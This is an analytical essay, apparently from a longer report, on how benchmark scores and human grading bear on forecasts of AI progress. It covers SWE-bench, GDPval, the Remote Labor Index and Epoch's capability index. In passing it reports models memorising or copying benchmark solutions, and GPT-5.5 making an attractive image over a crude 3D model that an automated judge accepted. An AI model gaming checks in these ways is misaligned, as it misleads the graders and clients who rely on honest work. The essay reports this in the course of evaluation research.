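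METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard. Eleven had failed the tests, so the main evidence is the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the developers' tests had missed. In one case, the agent wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. It worked as well as the human version, but it was longer and did not use a helper function the project already had.

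Zero out of four is very weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about 60%. The reviewers also were not maintainers of the projects. When METR posted the study on LessWrong as *METR Research Update*, one commenter objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users want.

In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by humans, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, but it said that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook missing tests, which was generous to the agents.

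The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how noisy the verdicts are and divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score after that adjustment, and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

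METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points, still large at the low end. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, it found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of flawed tests suggests that false rejections are more common than that, so METR may have slightly overestimated the gap.

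The two studies reached different conclusions about how bad the code is, but their requirements also differed. The 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a fault, which was enough to disqualify all four passing attempts. The human patches were also much longer in the 2025 study, averaging over 500 changed lines against about 17 in the 2026 study.

### What the gap does to a trend

The gap between passing tests and being merged probably isn't constant, which makes it harder for forecasters to correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the merge rate hardly moved because maintainers rejected much of the newly passing code for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, and its improvement was mostly in code quality. A forecaster who tracked only the test score would have seen fast progress and then almost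 none, although the progress a maintainer would care about came mostly in the second step.

Across all five models, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the models that led the field at release are included. In one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR rightly considers the evidence for the slower trend weak.

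The size of the delay is easier to estimate, because METR converted both the maintainers' verdicts and the test results into time horizons. By the maintainers' verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of about 8 minutes. By the test results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a horizon of 4 minutes in June 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 31 minutes in February 2025. Mergeable code therefore seems to arrive seven to 15 months after code that passes the tests. For the invented job with checkable and uncheckable tasks, the assumed delay was two years. The horizons are rough, since SWE-bench has few long tasks, and GPT-5's was only 2 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts.

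METR also warns against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. A rejected patch can also be useful. In the 2025 study, METR staff estimated that an average attempt needed 42 more minutes of human work, while a developer took 78 minutes to do the whole task. That leaves 36 minutes for instructing the agent and reading its code before the developer starts losing time. The tasks came from a METR trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI than without it, so developers apparently use up those 36 minutes quickly.

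### GDPval

Most office work has no test suite, so people have to grade it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their past work into tasks, each with a request, a finished product and usually some reference files. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a quote for a client, using a price list and international standards that it has to find online. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

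To score a model, a professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work ranks equal to or above the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% when the benchmark came out. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% in February 2026, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

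Pairs of human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Suppose, ignoring ties, that each grader independently reaches the right verdict with probability $q$. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives a $q$ of about 0.82. A model whose work was better than the human's on every task would score only about 82%, as if a verifier made both kinds of error 18% of the time. The real ceiling is probably higher, because graders are likely to disagree mostly about close calls, and a much better model would produce fewer of them. But nobody knows how high the ceiling is, so a forecast of when models will reach 90% on GDPval has the same weakness as one for SWE-bench Verified.

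The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders particularly liked Claude's formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. It is hard to tell how a paying client would weigh presentation against accuracy.

GDPval's main limit is that each task gives the agent all the context it needs in one prompt. The agent submits its work once and never has to ask a colleague anything. The tasks also leave out proprietary software and most tacit knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the prompts, the models did worse. Finding out what the client wants is a large part of many of these occupations, and a GDPval score measures almost none of that work.

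### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that had already been sold. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, most from freelancers on the platform Upwork, each with its brief, input files and finished product. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours. They include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web games.

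Three evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

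Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, far more than on GDPval. But when almost every project fails, two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The high figure shows that people can recognise a failed project, but they may still disagree about which few succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve.

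### Why 74% and 4% can both be right

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Benchmark | Usual product | Average human time | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 7 hours | Professionals, against human work | 74% |
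| APEX-Agents | Written answers | 2 hours | An AI model, against a list of facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Video, audio, 3D models, design | 29 hours | Trained evaluators, against human work | 4% |

All three claim to measure valuable digital work, but depending on which one they picked, a forecaster could conclude that agents had nearly caught up with professionals or that agents could do almost nothing. Task length alone doesn't explain the difference, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a score well below GDPval's. Its tasks were deliberately made hard for models, and the relevant files were hidden among irrelevant ones.

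The kind of product matters more, because models are much better with text than with images, sound or 3D shapes. The Remote Labor Index leans heavily towards visual and audio work because its evaluators had to be able to see or hear the result in a web viewer. That rule excluded back-end programming, where agents do relatively well. Many of the agents were further limited by using a Linux desktop, which doesn't run programs that designers rely on, such as Photoshop. A freelance project also has many parts, and a client may reject the whole project because one part is bad.

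Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since. In July 2026, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* listed Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 had earlier scored 16.1%, but on only 218 of the projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the other projects.

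Part of the rise comes from elicitation. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget is spent. The budget is $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Nobody has published results for an old model with the new setup, so the models' share of the increase is unknown.

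The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from these results but gave up. On METR's software tasks, agents succeed less often when the task takes people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases. Agents can finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's trend may therefore describe progress in software well but be of very little use for forecasting progress in freelance animation.

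### A company that set out to double its output

Even a perfect sample of tasks would not show what happens when a firm gives agents to its staff. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told the engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and based their estimates on the 564 developers with at least three active months.

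Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by the end of the study. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came as they kept using it.

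Estimates of the average effect since adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the estimates may partly reflect productive developers using it more. He and colleagues are confident about the direction of the effect but much less confident about its size. They consider the company close to a best case.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased more than routine maintenance, but the researchers can't tell how many of the bug fixes repaired faults that AI had introduced.

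Reviewers could not keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written human comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

(The first two rows are relative to early 2025.)

By these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. If the company had still required written comments on 39% of pull requests, total volume could have grown only about 1.7 times instead of tripling. The company sped up by letting software check most of the code. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, but that coarse measure would miss faults that take a year to cause trouble.

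### Why output lags behind skill

The review queue is one reason benchmark scores can rise more than a firm's output. An agent that writes twice as much code does not double what the firm ships if the same people still have to review it. A benchmark of code writing can leave out review and still be valid.

The effect of AI can depend on how long people have used the tools. In the company that He and colleagues studied, it was a factor of 1.5 three months after adoption and 2.0 after nine. A model's benchmark score is available on the day the model comes out, before anyone has learned to work with it. The type of code also matters. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and colleagues think this may help explain why METR's trial, on mature open-source projects, found that AI made developers 19% slower.

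Customers may also not need more code, and He and colleagues did not measure what the added code accomplished. Pull requests are a crude measure even of quantity, because a spelling correction counts as much as a new feature. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. If the estimates are right, they measure quantity better than pull requests do, but a large change can still be worthless.

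The company data would have been most useful for forecasting if it had shown how much output rises with benchmark scores. The researchers tried to estimate the effect of three model releases but couldn't, because each coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a made-up release date in August 2025, before the first of the three, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. The best time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about three and a half hours in August 2025 to about 12 hours the following February. Pull requests per developer at this company rose by a factor of about 1.7 between July and April. One company's records can't establish much more than that both measures rose.

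### Human verdicts as data for a forecast

Human grading is expensive, but more so for some benchmarks than others. For the main GDPval results, OpenAI took three samples per model on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample. Each of these 1,980 comparisons took more than an hour, which adds up to about a year of full-time expert work per model. The Remote Labor Index requires far less grading time. Three evaluators each spend an average of 11.4 minutes per project, or about 137 hours in total per agent. Running Fable 5 on all 240 projects could cost $36,000 on top of the grading. A full run of GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified cost $225 and required no human grading.

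High costs mean few results, and results near the bottom of the scale carry little information. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.17% in February 2026. That was an increase of only four projects, from six to ten, so a forecaster would have had no good reason to trust a trend line based on it. Extending the rise in log-odds gives 8% or 9% for July, about half of what Fable 5 achieved. Even Fable 5's 38 successes leave a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%, before counting any disagreement between evaluators.

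Mazeika and colleagues partly solve this by also having evaluators compare agents with each other and converting the verdicts to Elo ratings. Two agents can both fail a project while one gets much closer, so the ratings show progress long before the success rate does. Evaluators agreed on 57% of these comparisons, compared with 33% expected by chance, so each verdict is noisier.

METR's human patches suggest a way to detect whether evaluators are becoming stricter over time. Whoever runs the benchmark could include a fixed set of old products in every round of grading and check whether the acceptance rate changes. Measuring an acceptance rate near 68% to within five points would require about 330 old products per round, compared with the 47 that METR used.

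Automated graders are the obvious way to save money, but they can make errors that ruin a forecast. On GDPval, an AI grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety built a similar judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on four earlier models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%. When applied to two new models, the judge more than doubled their success rates compared with human grading. It gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from humans, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

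The judge's ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so a buyer could use it to choose between models. But a forecaster who relied on the judge would have seen about twice as much progress, in log-odds, as the human evaluators did. In one task that shows how this can happen, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and then produced an attractive picture with an image generator. A judge can only discover this by opening the 3D file and inspecting it.

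Grading might take less human work if people checked only the decisions where the judge is unreliable. The judge accepted about 45 of Opus 4.8's 240 products, and human evaluators accepted 20. If the judge seldom rejects good work, people would only need to check the 45 products it accepted and a random sample of perhaps 40 others, which would cut the human work by almost two-thirds. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published how often its judge rejects work that people would accept, so someone would have to measure that first, and again for each new generation of models.

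## What happens to benchmarks once they are popular

SWE-bench Verified costs a few hundred dollars to run and needs no human graders, so developers could afford to report a score with every new model, and many did. On 19 February, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counted SWE-bench among the benchmarks that laboratories love to list in their announcements. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too.

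### From 33% to 96% in 26 months

When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried. The later figures in the table come from Binksmith and colleagues (December 2024 and May 2025), OpenAI's withdrawal notice (August 2025 and February 2026), and the business report that gave 96% for October 2026.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds per month |
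|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | −0.70 | – |
| December 2024 | 62% | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| May 2025 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | 1.44 | 0.06 |
| October 2026 | 96% | 3.18 | 0.22 |

(The first gain is probably too high, because other models may already have beaten GPT-4o in August 2024.)

OpenAI noted that progress had slowed in the six months before its announcement. In log-odds, most of the slowdown had come a year earlier, but even that slowdown depends on the maximum score we assume. If no agent could pass the faulty tasks OpenAI found, the maximum would be 83.6%, and the monthly gain in log-odds would have risen from 0.12 in early 2025 to 0.17 that summer and 0.21 in the six months that OpenAI called slow.

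If the business report's 96% is right, there was no hard ceiling at 83.6%, and scores rose unusually fast after OpenAI had stopped trusting them. Models improved a lot in 2026, so the later gains may be real, but they aren't a sound basis for extrapolation without other evidence.

OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, lasted only until July. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three further candidates. DeepSWE has 113 programming problems that people wrote for the benchmark, with solutions about 5.5 times as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis has adopted it, and GPT-5.5 solved 70%. In ProgramBench, agents must recreate 200 existing programs from their behaviour. No agent had passed all the tests for any program, and the best agent had passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. ITBench-AA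 has 59 incidents in which an agent must find out why a computer system failed, and the top score was 46.7%.

Forecasters don't yet have a good substitute among these benchmarks. Scores on DeepSWE started at about the level SWE-bench Verified reached after nine months, so it may saturate soon. ProgramBench has plenty of room for scores to rise, but 3% is only six programs, too few to fit a trend.

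### Four effects of popularity

When a benchmark is popular, forecasters have more data, but developers also have a reason to optimise their models and scaffolds for one kind of task. Contamination can increase as people copy and discuss the tasks online, and the benchmark may saturate sooner.

Anyone can see the extra data and the saturation on a leaderboard. Optimisation and contamination are much harder to identify because both raise scores, as does a better model. To separate them, researchers would need results on fresh tasks:

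| Cause of a higher score | Original tasks | New tasks of the same kind | Other programming work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Rises | No change | No change |
| Optimisation for bug fixing | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| General improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The SWE-bench Verified record covers only the original tasks. Optimisation isn't necessarily a problem for a forecast of bug fixing, since training a model to fix bugs does make it better at fixing them. It becomes a problem when the forecaster uses the trend to predict progress in other work.

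OpenAI tested directly for contamination by giving GPT-5 15 turns per task to elicit what three other models had memorized. GPT-5 was given the correct solution, so a judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models had memorized some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word.

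This shows that contamination happened, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to any model's score. The same method found rarer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, but top scores there still rose steeply. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain most of the recent progress on programming benchmarks, although some models copied solutions on SWE-bench Pro in other ways.

It is also unclear how much of the contamination came from popularity. The fixes were on GitHub before anyone made them into a benchmark, and OpenAI warned on the day of release that models had probably trained on them. An obscure benchmark made from the same projects would have had much the same problem.

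### How often benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks. They compared the best score $s_1$ on each benchmark with the fifth-best $s_5$ and asked whether the gap was large relative to the uncertainty in the scores:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$ is the standard error of the gap. When the top five models have nearly the same score, $R$ is close to 0 and the saturation index $S$ is close to 1. The researchers called a benchmark saturated if $S$ was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were.

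That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. A benchmark with 500 tasks therefore counts as if it had about 22. If its best agent scores 81% and its fifth-best 77%, the index is 0.90 with the square root, which is clearly saturated, and 0.09 with all 500 tasks, which is not. The study sorts benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18.3% stayed in the same category when the researchers repeated their analysis with the full numbers. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the correlation was 0.92), so the study is a better guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than to how many are saturated.

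The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If five models all scored 3%, the index would be 1, even though the benchmark would be almost entirely unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues define this as stagnation, but they admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but the trend was not statistically significant. The true effect of age could well be stronger, because the selection rules would mostly exclude old benchmarks that saturated and fell out of use. The researchers included only benchmarks with a reasonably current leaderboard, and those they took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports.

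After accounting for benchmarks' age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports. This is weak evidence that popularity is harmless, because their selection rules left out most unpopular benchmarks. Testing whether popularity shortens a benchmark's life would require comparing popular benchmarks with little-used ones, which seldom have enough scores to analyse.

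Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation either, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks put together by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. This finding is more useful to a forecaster, who can look up who wrote the tasks before choosing a benchmark.

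### Forecasts that outlast the benchmark

Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. SWE-bench Verified fits this range. Its scores rose by an average of about 1.8 in log-odds per year between August 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, scores on a benchmark go from 10% to 90% in less than two and a half years. A forecaster who waits a year for enough data to fit a curve has less than a year and a half left to make interesting predictions with it.

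Suppose the best agent scores 50% on a benchmark today. One forecaster expects the log-odds of its score to rise by 1.8 a year, and another expects half that. After one year, their predictions are 86% and 71%, so the result will probably show who was closer. After four years, their predictions are 99.9% and 97.3%. The forecasters still disagree by a factor of two about the pace of progress, but a few faulty tasks could hide the difference.

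People may also stop running the benchmark before the forecast date arrives. Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecast was that agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, almost two years after OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Their 95% interval for RE-Bench runs to May 2033, so somebody would have to keep testing new models on those seven tasks for eight years to find out whether the interval was right.

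For these reasons, a forecast several years ahead needs either a measure without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon, or a way to continue the trend on newer benchmarks. Both require scores that are comparable over time.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score reflects how few actions the agent needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same semi-private games.

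The difference came from the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard one. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

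OpenAI had complained about the official scaffold in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it was right about how much the settings matter.

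News coverage then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is 55 points higher than Sol. The mismatched comparison gives a difference of 92 points, 37 of which come from changing the harness.

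Both harnesses are reasonable, but they suit different forecasts. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and now publishes both results. Someone forecasting what customers will be able to do should prefer results that use the provider's features, because customers can use them too. The trend will then include improvements in the scaffold as well as the model, as Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation curve did. A fixed scaffold avoids this, but it can become unfair as developers train models to rely on features it lacks.

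Whether the benchmark still has room for higher scores also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra has practically saturated it in the Provider Adapter harness, but 37 points remain in the Standard harness.

SWE-bench Verified has smaller inconsistencies of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. The missing tasks probably matter very little, but Epoch AI's upgrade of its own scaffold in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch AI re-tested key models and removed the older results from its default chart, so the chart is consistent but covers less of the benchmark's history.

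### Many scores, few connections

Forecasters may lack the combination of data they need even when many comparable scores exist. In August 2026, Costa collected public data on 62 AI systems to see whether he could predict METR time horizons from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. He found compute estimates for 43 systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven had both.

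All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19, including all those from 2026, had no compute estimate. More testing of the leading closed models wouldn't supply the missing compute estimates, because their developers would still have to disclose the compute. METR could add some of the missing time horizons by testing open models, though these may not follow the same trend as closed ones.

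Costa probably overstates METR's share of the quantitative observations, which it puts at 52 of 71 (73%). METR had both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which makes exactly 52 observations, so Costa appears to have counted each system twice. If each system were counted once, METR's share would be 26 of 45 (58%), which is still a lot for one organisation.

These percentages come from a sample of systems that Costa chose partly for the compute analysis he had planned, and he says it is not a census. Another researcher could get quite different shares by including more benchmarks. The lack of overlap between compute and time horizons is more robust, since it results from what developers disclose and which models METR tests.

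### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The main remedy for short-lived benchmarks is to put them on a common scale, so that a new one can continue the trend when an old one saturates. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which connects benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI fits this formula to all the scores at once:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

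$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of a hard mathematics competition. In Epoch AI's published data, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, and GPT-5 has one only on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4o mini has scores on both, so it connects the two benchmarks.

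| Model | GSM8K | Log-odds | OTIS Mock AIME | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | −1.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 2.3 | 7% | −2.6 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 91% | 2.3 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\alpha_b$ be 1 for both benchmarks. GPT-4o mini is then 3.9 units more capable than Llama 2-7B, and GPT-5 is 4.9 units more capable than GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 is therefore 8.8 units more capable than Llama 2-7B, although the two models were not tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4o mini's two scores show that the competition is 4.9 units harder than GSM8K.

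The weakness of this comparison is that the result depends on which model links the two benchmarks. Using the original GPT-4, which scored 92% and 1% on them, puts GPT-5 10.9 units above Llama 2-7B instead of 8.8. Only five models in this data were tested on both benchmarks, and none scored above 7% on the competition, so all of them were near the top of one scale and the bottom of the other. A good link would be a model with middling scores on both, which requires the new benchmark to be released before the old one saturates, or to include some much easier tasks.

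Epoch AI reduces this problem by using many benchmarks and estimating a separate slope for each. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models, each with at least four scores. The agent benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench 2.0, DeepSWE, APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons, but not RE-Bench. The other benchmarks include FrontierMath, chess puzzles and older language tests.

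The result still depends on the shape of the curve. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Gains on the two tests were almost equal when measured in log-odds, with a slope of 0.98, but the slope was 1.31 in raw percentages. The ECI's S-shaped curve is a sensible choice for scores between 0% and 100%, but six models are too few to show that it is the right one.

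Epoch AI also rescales scores on benchmarks with a known error rate, so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. For the first version of FrontierMath, where 43% of the easier problems had errors, a score of 40% would become about 70%. This correction assumes that models always fail faulty problems, but on SWE-bench Verified, models often passed them. Applying it there with OpenAI's audit figures would have put the October 2026 score above 100%.

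### What an index value leaves out

Epoch AI set the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and calls the absolute values meaningless by themselves. Because an ECI value does not refer to any task, readers can learn from a forecast of 170 points how far above GPT-5 a model is expected to score, but not what it will be able to do.

Models with similar index values can also have very different strengths. In the data Epoch AI published with its explanation, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 133.6 points, and o1-mini has 135 to 137, depending on its reasoning setting. On the mathematics competition, o1-mini scored at least 45% and Claude 9%. But Claude did much better on SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' plain scaffold, so a forecaster who used only the index to choose a model for software repair would have picked the weaker one.

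Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny programming model from 2024, scored 35% on GSM8K, about the same as Llama 2-13B, although its index value is 21 points lower. Its developer may have optimised for that kind of problem, the training data may have contained the answers, or a programming model may be better at arithmetic than at the other tests. We can use the index to spot a score that is out of line with the rest, but not to identify the cause.

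A forecaster can make an index forecast concrete by converting it into an expected score on a particular benchmark. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points also corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. This conversion is useful for all but the longest horizons, though METR's results are now among the index's inputs. A forecast several years ahead would convert to scores close to 100% on most current benchmarks. The benchmarks with room for higher scores, such as the Remote Labor Index, have the fewest results from which to estimate a curve.
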